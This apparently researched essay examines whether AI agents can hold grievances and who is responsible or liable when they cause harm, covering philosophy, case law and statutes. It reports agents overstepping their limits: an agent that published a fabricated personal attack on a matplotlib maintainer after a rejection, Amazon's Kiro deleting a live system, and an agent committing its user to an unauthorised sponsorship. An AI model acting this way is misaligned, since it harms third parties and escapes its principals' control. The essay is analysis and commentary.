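Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced restrictions on users' abusive behaviour toward its models, in force since November 12. The rule covers "sustained and needless" cruelty, and Anthropic says it is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research are exempt, so a maintainer could tell Claude that its code is dreadful without breaking the rule.

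SmarterArticles suggests that the rule against cruelty may protect the model, the person being cruel, or everyone that person deals with later. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* gives some support to the second possibility, arguing that treating machines that seem conscious as if they had no feelings is psychologically unhealthy for us. Such a rule could therefore make sense even if no model has ever felt anything.

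### "Judge the code, not the coder"

MJ Rathbun's complaint was about discrimination, not cruelty. When it posted the link to its attack on Shambaugh, it added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by Willison). Fuqua, in *Agentic Smack Down*, says the slogan sounds perfectly reasonable in isolation. It resembles a principle many people accept about hiring and exams. Orchestras, for example, audition violinists behind a screen so that they judge only the playing.

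The principle works for the orchestra because the audition is meant to find the best playing. A children's chess tournament is meant to give children a game, so if the organisers turn away an adult master, it is no use protesting that they should judge the moves and not the player.

Matplotlib had reserved the task for beginners, and Fuqua calls such tasks "pedagogical infrastructure, not a task queue". The same reason would count against a veteran programmer who finished the task in five minutes. So the rule did depend on who wrote the code, but a rule based only on the code could not have served the same teaching purpose.

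The agent lost none of the things that the rule was meant to secure for beginners. A beginner who gets a first change accepted learns how to work with a project, gains confidence and may stay for years. An accepted change would not have retrained the models that MJ Rathbun ran on. The agent might have saved a useful note, but it could have done that after a rejection too. If its goal of contributing was a real interest, the rejection set that interest back, as keeping the dog off the sofa sets back the dog's interest, but the maintainers had never promised the agent a place.

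People could lose something, though. The beginners would have lost the task without the rule, and some operators would lose out under a broader ban on agents. A programmer with a hand injury, for example, might direct an agent by voice and check every line it produces. If a project rejected her code only because an agent had typed it, she might well have a familiar kind of discrimination complaint. Matplotlib's general policy could have accommodated her, since she could show that she understood the change. MJ Rathbun's operator, who was running a "social experiment", reported no such obstacle to writing code.

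The slogan is more convincing outside tasks reserved for beginners. In *Misaligned PRs*, Matt Mullenweg wrote from the perspective of the WordPress project that he probably would have accepted the original code. If an agent found a serious security hole and sent a correct fix, a maintainer who rejected it out of dislike for AI would be making a bad decision. But the software's users, rather than the agent, would have the grievance, because they would still be exposed to the security hole.

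Judging code sometimes requires asking who or what wrote it. Mullenweg wondered, for example, whether an AI contributor can license its code to a project at all, given that AI-created work can't be copyrighted. A maintainer can't answer that by reading the code.

Suppose, finally, that a maintainer acted only out of contempt for machines. Such contempt toward a human newcomer would be a wrong in itself, because it conveys that the person counts for less. Whether it could wrong an agent depends on whether the agent has interests. The slogan can't settle that, because it assumes the agent is someone who can suffer discrimination.

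### Whose complaint is it?

An agent's complaint can be worth answering even if the agent has no grievance. Suppose the cycling agent's deleted post correctly explained how to fit a chain, and the site allows posts by agents. Then the deletion was a mistake, whether an agent or a person points it out. The staff can restore the post without deciding whether machines can be conscious.

The complaint may also belong to the operator. If a bicycle repair shop runs the agent and paid the site for an account, the shop may have lost customers because of the deletion. The shop's owner has interests and perhaps a contract, so the owner may have a legitimate complaint even if the agent's post was badly written. The site's staff would have to ask the owner whether the shop supports the appeal.

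The last consideration is any interest of the agent's own, which is the hardest to establish. Neither a sound argument about bicycle chains nor a loss to the shop shows that the agent has such an interest. The symmetric framing does not distinguish between these, so an onlooker who agrees with the agent about the code, or sympathises with a programmer who relies on an agent, may conclude that the agent itself has been wronged.

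It is also unclear who would hold the interest. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes Chalmers's concern that a single widely used model may be many moral patients. If each running session were a separate patient, the one whose code the maintainer rejected might have ended before the complaint was posted, in which case restoring the request would not help it.

### Care without equal standing

If there is a modest chance that agents have interests, it makes sense to take precautions in proportion to that chance and to the possible harm, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* recommends. The precautions already in use are proportionate. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation or keeping a retired model's weights takes few resources, and people give up little by not tormenting a model for fun. Most of these duties would fall on developers and operators, and a maintainer might have to do little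 more than avoid gratuitous cruelty.

We can owe food and shelter to a dog without treating it as a party to a dispute. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* similarly holds that an AI system may deserve direct moral consideration without having full moral status or the stronger protections that come with it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, distinguish a mere moral patient from a person, who is "a self-authenticating source of valid claims" and so can make demands on others in their own right. Borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, they say that being a person requires a lasting capacity for a sense of justice and a lasting capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without feeling anything. So it would be a mistake to assume that AI agents could never have real claims, or that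 kindness would be all we owed them.

But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current agents have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them unless somebody deliberately builds them in. Even then, they expect an artificial person's claims to differ substantially from ours, because it would have a different kind of identity and different conditions for continuing to exist. A right not to have one's weights deleted, for example, would mean nothing to a human.

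In the matplotlib dispute, the agent has a grievance comparable to Shambaugh's only if it had interests, closing its request damaged those interests, and the maintainers owed it a chance at a task they had set aside for beginners. The last condition seems false even if we grant the other two. Shambaugh's grievance requires much less. He had a reputation, and the agent published invented details about him as fact.

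## If an agent acts on its own, is any human responsible?

MJ Rathbun's operator says they neither ordered the agent's attack on Shambaugh nor read it before it went out. If that is true, and if an AI agent can't deserve blame, then perhaps nobody does. That would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions for blame because nobody controlled or foresaw what the system did. Treating the agent as the other party to the dispute might have let a human escape deserved blame, but only if there was no such gap.

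### From candles to lifts

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the term with an argument about machines that learn. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias attributes the difference to control. Operators can control a machine when they know what it will do, whether from a manual or, as with candles, from common knowledge. But no manual can list everything a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so its operators can't fully control it. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error, and they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and mistakes are part of how such a system learns.

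In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and it would have learned from experience since then. The commanding officer's orders would have influenced the attack but not determined it. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that we found morally compelling. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because we owe even our enemies someone who can be held responsible for killing them.

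Adapted to AI agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is to blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an AI agent acts on its own, no human has that control or foresight.
3. The agent itself cannot be to blame.
4. Someone is responsible for an act only if they are to blame for it.
5. So when an AI agent acts on its own, nobody is responsible for what it does.

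The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The premise that the agent cannot be to blame looks safe for today's agents, on both List's view and Véliz's. Sparrow explicitly takes a morally responsible person to be an appropriate target of praise or blame. Matthias is less strict and also mentions a person who should be able to explain their intentions when asked.

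### What exactly goes missing

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher considers what happens when people want to punish someone for harm from a robot but nobody deserves it. He thinks compensation is the easier problem, because the law can make somebody pay without proving fault. But on the theory of punishment he uses, people deserve to be punished only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and a robot's makers may have been none of these. People will still want to punish someone. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and in which they base punishment more on what the wrongdoer deserves than on what would deter others. He worries that they will settle for punishing a scapegoat.

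*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | In the disputes over software maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Possibly anyone who meant the insults in MJ Rathbun's post |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain to each other why something happened | The operator couldn't say which model had changed the personality file |
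| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its conduct to citizens | Nothing, since AISI published an account of its own test and MJ Rathbun's operator was a private person |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | An operator who checked what the agent wrote to strangers |

Unlike the others, the last of these gaps exists before anything goes wrong. It also doesn't excuse anyone. An operator who never considered whether an agent might hurt somebody lacked the awareness that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have in mind, but we often blame people for that kind of thoughtlessness.

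### Leaving the gate open

If a dog owner leaves the garden gate open and the dog bites the postman, we blame the owner, who didn't choose the bite or know who would be bitten, because anyone can foresee that a loose dog might bite someone. Some people apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They argue that operators have enough control and foresight to be responsible, because they can foresee the general kind of harm and they control whether the agent runs without restraints.

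Matthias and Sparrow both allow for this. Sparrow says it would be fair to hold the designers responsible if their negligence led to the bombing, and Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers. They claim only that harm can also occur when no one has been careless. Matthias argues that the loss of control is often unavoidable, because the machine works too fast for a human to follow or because no expert is there to watch it. He gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat its purpose. He also thinks we cannot do without such machines.

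Very little of this applies to an agent that writes blog posts. A post takes only a few minutes to read, so the operator could presumably have read what the agent wrote. Nobody needed the project either.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also weakens his argument to some extent. Children make decisions that their commanders don't control, yet they aren't fully responsible for them, and Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will be in a similar position. But people severely condemn a commander for arming children, whatever the children go on to do. Sparrow's worry is about also holding the commander entirely responsible for each killing. An operator may likewise be clearly to blame for running a badly supervised agent, while it remains arguable how far the operator is to blame for one particular post. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether, of two equally careless operators, the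 one whose agent happens to cause harm deserves more blame.

Danaher considers a broader version of the reply, that it is always reckless to create a machine that can act on its own and do harm. He rejects it as unfair because we don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way. He seems right to reject a blanket rule, but his objection doesn't excuse someone who ignored a specific and fairly obvious risk.

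People may also blame the wrong person for carelessness. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in December 2025, instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have intervened once the agent had started. But they also report that Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended this rule to its agent. Someone could have extended it, but probably not the engineer.

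A careful operator is a harder case for this reply. Suppose someone gives an agent few permissions and approves each message, and the agent still finds a way to publish something vicious that no reasonable person would have expected. This operator took precautions, so they aren't at fault in the way the dog owner was for leaving the gate open.

### Bridges also collapse

Other philosophers say that a harm with nobody to blame is nothing new. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates those who doubt that technology creates such gaps from those who accept that it does but aren't very concerned. Tigard, one of the doubters, opposes both the pessimists who want to stop using AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that there is one (*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*). Köhler and co-authors similarly think that AI has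 not fundamentally changed how we assign responsibility, which still falls on the people involved. In terms of the argument above, they deny that an agent's conduct is beyond human control and foresight just because the agent acts on its own.

Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are less concerned. They concede that AI may do harm for which nobody is to blame, but point out that bridges also occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such harms from AI if its makers kept failures as rare as technically feasible and didn't expose particular people to unfair risks. Matthias himself gives an example of this kind, in which a technician steering a Mars rover by remote control loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

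Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this is close to circular. Engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but what counts as reasonable care with AI is itself in dispute, so we can't say that everyone took it. The operator of MJ Rathbun could argue that the standard of care was unclear, since no code of practice told hobbyists how to supervise an agent in February 2026. But people expected publishers to read what they publish long before there were AI agents.

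Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the gap in blame existed before learning machines, and they trace it to the problem of many hands. When a government department wrongly stops someone's benefits, one official may have entered the data, another written the rule and a third signed the letter, and each did something minor and excusable. AI adds more contributors. In the matplotlib case, contributors to OpenClaw wrote the default personality file, a model may have changed it after contact with Moltbook, a possibly different model wrote the post, and the operator wasn't watching.

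Giessler's *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), a set of student slides on the case, attributes to Floridi the idea that responsibility "evaporates" in such a chain, where everyone has some but nobody has enough for it to function. This is plausible as a description of how people feel, but as a claim about what they deserve, it seems to assume a fixed amount of responsibility that is divided among everyone involved. If three people carelessly leave the same gate open on the same evening, each is just as careless as someone who does it alone.

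### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the fixed amount too, and argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and told the parents it had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he ought to tell them.

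Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability is that a person owes an answer for a harm if they caused it or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they weren't careless. So Kiener can accept that nobody is to blame for what an agent did and still hold that someone is responsible, because he doesn't think responsibility requires blame.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, and Dan fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan both owe the victims an explanation, and that adding testers, regulators and designers to the story wouldn't release either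 of them. Dealing with so many people would be difficult in practice, and he suggests that those with a higher degree of responsibility may be the right people to approach first.

Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgment, denies that the lorry driver owes an answer in this sense. Even if Kiener is right that the driver does, the answer may be short. Kiener thinks something like "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough when the driver clearly took care. That would satisfy someone who wants an explanation, but not the people Danaher describes, who look for someone who deserves punishment. Kiener's account more or less closes Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in moral accountability, but it doesn't narrow their gap in culpability.

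Other accounts ask people to take on responsibility. Goetze says designers and operators can bear "vicarious responsibility" for what a system does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone accept responsibility for a machine's future conduct in return for the prestige of an office. This might work for a general, but it works badly for MJ Rathbun's operator, who had no office and took care to stay anonymous. Kiener's account has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering. The operator owed Shambaugh an answer during the week of silence, whether or not they had agreed to give one.

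### The operator before, during and after the post

The operator contributed to the agent's act over a much longer period than the act itself, and their control and foresight changed during that time. All these replies treat the act as a single event.

Before the post, the operator chose nearly everything that mattered. They gave the agent accounts, let it publish without approval, connected it to Moltbook and ran it with a personality file that included an instruction not to stand down. They were sending it to projects that turn down plenty of code, so a rejection was bound to come, and an ugly reaction was fairly predictable given its instructions, though they couldn't have foreseen Shambaugh or the details of the post. If a model wrote the worst lines in the file, the operator was at fault for not reading it. They had evidently considered that the agent might do damage, since they kept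 it away from their own data.

The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing for the hours in which the agent researched Shambaugh, wrote the post and published it. If the operator's account is true, no human directed the agent during that time or chose words such as "fiefdom". If the operator did order the attack, there is no gap. Nguyen and colleagues add that the agent went from a rejected request to a published attack faster than any human overseer could have intervened. That is true of an overseer who checks the agent's work only after it is published. But an approval step would have held the post until the operator had read it, however fast the agent wrote, and the decision to do without one came earlier.

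So the operator can be responsible for the harm even though they weren't there. But according to Strawson, we resent an injury for the attitude behind it, and Shambaugh received a contemptuous post though possibly no one felt contempt for him. The operator's attitude was closer to indifference about what might happen to strangers. That leaves nobody to blame for the spite, but this is a much narrower gap in responsibility than the one Matthias and Sparrow describe, because the operator can still be blamed for the damage.

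The operator's excuses became much weaker once the post was out. Matthias says that an agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", and that the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. That excuse ends when the creator learns of the fault. The agent ran for six more days. If the operator knew about the post, they chose to leave the agent running. If they didn't know, they had gone days without checking what their agent was saying in public, while it kept sending code to other maintainers. In their defence, the agent had apologised and they may have thought the matter closed. But they controlled the machine and could have turned it off while they found out what had gone wrong. They are to blame for leaving it on, whether or not they are also to blame for the insults, and no theory of learning machines excuses that.

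### The people who made the tools

OpenClaw's developers played their part mainly before the post, by writing the default personality file. They could foresee that some users would give public accounts to an agent with that file. It is harder to say which developers are to blame, since Nguyen and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and no designated owner. The developers had no part in writing the post, and they couldn't have stopped the agent afterwards because the software has no central kill switch and its licence lets anyone go on using it. They can fairly be asked to change the defaults, for example by requiring approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person.

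One developer's model wrote the post while the operator was away, and a refusal would have prevented it. But developers train models to refuse long before any particular request, and a request for a blog post about an unfair gatekeeper doesn't look especially sinister. No single developer saw all of the agent's work, either. The developer may have trained its model carelessly or reasonably, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing which model wrote the post.

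### Nobody responsible, or nobody to be found?

Much of Shambaugh's frustration in February came from the identification problem, not from a responsibility gap. He had no doubt that whoever deployed the agent was responsible, but he couldn't find them.

The two problems can occur separately. If MJ Rathbun's profile had carried the operator's full name and address, the operator would have been easy to identify, but the arguments about control and foresight would still have applied. In the British test in July, everyone could learn that AISI had run the agents, but people could still argue about whether anyone there deserved blame for the people Mythos 5 invented. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related argument, that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

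These problems also need different remedies. Registering agents, verifying who holds an account and keeping logs all help to find a person, but they don't help a victim whose harm is nobody's fault. For that, a community can set standards of care, require someone to accept responsibility in advance, or decide not to allow the agent. Even clear standards of care don't help when nobody can identify the operator.

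Nguyen and colleagues make a bolder claim than either of these. They argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and software make it impossible to hold anyone to account, and they call this constitutive AI unaccountability. To find the conditions that produce it, they analysed 15 papers and then 27 interviews originally collected for a wider project, with 13 technical specialists, 7 legal specialists and 7 people who work on AI's place in organisations and society. They identified 20 conditions, such as diffusion of responsibility within an organisation or a system too opaque to explain. Another is that the people who build AI often don't know that standards for their work exist, which looks a lot like a gap in active responsibility. This condition came up only in the interviews.

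They then turned the 20 conditions into questions and answered them for OpenClaw, using the project's documentation, Shambaugh's first post and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the conditions, but not people deferring to the AI's judgment, claims that AI is too complex to govern, or pressure for profit.

The 17 are very different things, so the total is less damning than it sounds. Some hold for any software, such as that the agent isn't a legal person and can't learn from punishment. Another is that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, but much ordinary free software has the same licence. Several are about the difficulty of identifying people. For example, Nguyen and colleagues say an outcome can't be traced to a particular decision or person, partly because nobody had to register the agent. They acknowledge that a single case involving an unusually autonomous system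 can't show how far the method generalises.

The paper draws most attention to what it calls an inverted form of anthropomorphism. Usually people know that a system is an AI and who operates it, and the risk is that they treat it as a person anyway. Here, the agent had a constructed identity that could pass for human and was the only visible actor, so observers had "no structural basis" for attributing the attack to anyone else. The point about visibility is fair, but the claim that the agent could pass for human is harder to accept, because its whole complaint was that Shambaugh had rejected it for being an AI. Shambaugh also had a basis for looking beyond the agent, since he knew that agents have operators and said so on the pull request page.

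Nguyen and colleagues write that the absent operator "could have prevented the behavior". If so, the operator is an obvious candidate for blame, and the case shows only that nobody could reach a responsible person for over a week, not that none existed. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that they mean accountability in Bovens's sense, which was indeed missing in the first week. But the operator eventually sent a message, and that alone provided some accountability. The operator chose what to explain and stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh got some answers but the operator still faced few consequences.

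The word "constitutive" fits only some of the conditions on the list, as Nguyen and colleagues partly concede. They place the conditions on a scale, from those that existing measures can meet, such as allocating responsibility clearly within an organisation, to those that no measure can meet, such as remorse in an AI system that lacks the capacity for it. Where no measure can meet the condition, they say, accountability can only be relocated or contained, for example by making a human liable regardless of fault or by restricting where people may use the system.

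### Would it help to make the agent a party?

If the maintainers had treated MJ Rathbun as the other party, demanded an explanation, found it guilty and banned it, they would have been no closer to identifying the person behind it. Everyone already knew the agent's name. A name helps only if someone can connect it to a person, because that person can change the instructions or switch the machine off.

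Punishing the agent might have made people who wanted someone to punish feel better. Danaher compares this with an episode of the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which the hotel owner, Basil Fawlty, thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He thinks we would be tricking ourselves into believing we had found a deserving target. He also warns that companies could design robots to attract blame that would otherwise fall on the companies. Nothing suggests that OpenClaw's developers wrote "You're becoming someone" for that reason, but a company that wanted to avoid blame might find such a line useful.

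The agent seems a natural candidate for blame only when it comes to the spite, since there may have been no human behind it. If an agent could really feel contempt, naming it as a party would identify who was responsible for the spite and give Shambaugh someone to resent. For the agents we have now, it seems better to admit that perhaps nobody meant the insults, and to ask the operator why the agent was still running six days later.

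## Who answers in court when an AI agent harms someone?

An AI agent can't be a defendant because it has no legal personhood. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, adds in a guide to the subject that an agent can't pay damages or appear in court. Some people want to change this, but for now a claim over an agent's conduct has to be made against a person or a company. A court can make an agent's operator explain why the agent was still running and pay for what the agent did.

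### Four routes to a human or a company

Negligence is the most flexible route to liability. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, gives a hypothetical in which a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a self-driving car accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can prove every element of negligence: the company had a duty to provide a reasonably safe product, it breached that duty by not testing for road closures, the crash would not have happened without the fault, and the pedestrian has medical bills.

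An AI agent's autonomy complicates foreseeability, because a careless defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a careful person would have expected, and nobody can predict which false sentence a language model will write. A familiar reply in the debate about responsibility gaps is that foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts this as a reason to impose some duty of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the fault when several people could have foreseen the harm. Yao is right, although courts have long had to divide fault between careless people on imperfect evidence.

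Under the law of principal and agent, the claimant must show that the principal, the person the agent acted for, authorised the act. Frankfurt Kurnit describes three ways to show this. Actual authority comes from instructions, settings or a habit of letting the agent do such things. Apparent authority arises when the principal has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent was authorised. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits.

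Agency law fits software awkwardly, because a legal agent has to consent to the role. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. But the same questions about authority still arise. Yao recounts a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers could argue that someone who sends out a negotiator appears to have authorised it to negotiate, and Heyneman could argue he had only asked for meetings. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

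These rules work better for contracts than for insults. MJ Rathbun's operator never led Shambaugh to believe anything about the agent's authority, and an operator who stays hidden gives outsiders no impression of that authority.

To make an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing, the claimant has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. Whether someone counts as an employee depends largely on whether the employer controlled how they did the work. A courier who knocks someone down on a short detour for coffee is still acting within the scope of the job, but one who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend is on what lawyers call a frolic, and the employer is not liable.

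An operator who leaves the method to the agent looks more like the client of an independent contractor than like an employer, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. An agent that attacks a stranger may also seem to have acted outside the scope of its work. A more basic problem is that vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong committed by the employee. An agent without legal duties can't commit a wrong, so a court would have to stretch the doctrine to apply it.

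A claimant can sue the developer under product liability law. In a strict liability claim, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked guardrails or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions, and expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. The developer may reply that the operator's instructions, or something the agent learned later, caused the harm. Product liability law also developed around physical products that injure people or damage property, so it is poorly suited to claims about damaged reputations.

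Under computer-misuse laws, a company may also have to answer in court for what its agent does, even when the agent is following a user's instructions. In March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had told Comet to log in, but Amazon had not agreed, and the court thought Amazon would probably win its case against Perplexity. The case has gone to an appeals court.

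### Finding the step where things went wrong

Yao proposes a way to choose between these routes. The court would examine the step that caused the harm rather than classify the whole incident, using the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. It would ask whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

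If the harmful step was a means to the human's goal, as with the Davos sponsorship, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. If the agent had replaced the goal with one of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic. Either way, liability tends to shift from the user to the developer, who built a system that could take such steps without checking. A user who approved the step, or knowingly gave the agent blanket authority, may still be partly at fault.

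The matplotlib attack is one of Yao's four test cases. The operator gave the agent a lawful goal, but the agent departed from it by turning criticism into a personal attack, which it published without review. Yao makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may still bear primary liability if the system let an agent publish damaging claims without a review step.

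Dividing the episode into stages is useful because the operator's control changed so much. The contractor comparison is less convincing. Someone who hires a builder can usually escape liability for the builder's methods, partly because the victim can sue the builder. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao has to have the victim sue the developer instead. That is reasonable when the developer sells a finished product. With OpenClaw, it would mean suing volunteers who gave their software away, while the operator would have a better defence the less they supervised the agent. Yao's exceptions for warning signs and knowing delegation reduce this problem, but it would be simpler to start with the operator's own carelessness.

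Yao also recognises that whoever controls the log may have reasons to lose it, and suggests that courts treat missing or doctored records as evidence against that party. This would work against a company in court, but it wouldn't help a victim who can't find the operator of an agent running on a home computer. Yao presents the framework as a proposal for how courts should decide cases and acknowledges that nobody has yet compared it with actual rulings.

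### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada dealt with a version of the argument that an AI should answer for itself. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused the refund because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

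Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The famous version of the argument is therefore Rivers's paraphrase. Taken literally, the airline's position was even bolder, because it also covered human representatives, and companies are routinely held liable for them.

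Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He then applied the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, that the information was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had lost money by relying on it, and his reliance was reasonable because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

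The decision is well known, but it has limited legal weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal, where Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented Air Canada. The facts were also easy, because the company had put the chatbot on its own website to talk to its own customers. Shambaugh wasn't anyone's customer and didn't act on anything MJ Rathbun told him, so a claim of negligent misrepresentation would not have helped him. But Rivers's answer to the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity doesn't depend on those facts.

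### California's ban on blaming autonomy

California has since enacted a similar rule, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Legislature's analysis, the law is largely preemptive, because no defendant had yet tested such a defence in court.

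The law does not make anyone automatically liable. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill would impose strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. A claimant still has to prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires. Defendants can still invoke constitutional protection for speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post.

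A defendant may therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, but not that the AI did it by itself. This distinction is awkward, and the Legislature's analysis confuses it further by stating that the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. The wording of the statute will presumably prevail. If so, someone in the position of MJ Rathbun's operator could not avoid liability in California by arguing that the agent wrote the post. They could argue that no hobbyist in February 2026 would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer, and a jury would weigh that against the instruction in the agent's personality file not to stand down. They could also blame the developer, and the jury might then have to divide the fault.

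### New rules in Europe and Colorado

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) should make it easier for people in the European Union to claim against the makers of defective software. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies computers, and the agent deletes someone's family photographs. The owner has to prove that the agent was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the owner shows that it is likely.

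An agent's autonomy is much less of an obstacle to liability under these rules. When a court judges whether a product was defective, it considers the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

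However, the directive wouldn't help much with a hostile post. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, but not harm to reputation. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a victim who became clinically depressed might have a claim if they could show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may rule out claims against OpenClaw's volunteers. Victims can still bring claims under national defamation and negligence law.

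Member states have to write these rules into their own law, and many were slow to do so. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Colorado has taken a narrower approach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a law on May 14 that covers automated tools used in "consequential decisions" about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. The law's text, published by the Colorado General Assembly, divides fault between deployers and developers only in discrimination claims.

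If an employer's screening software unlawfully rejected older applicants, for example, the court would divide the fault between the employer and the software company according to what each had done wrong. The software company would be liable only if the employer had used the tool in a way the company intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither could use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. Under the law, using an automated tool is no defence.

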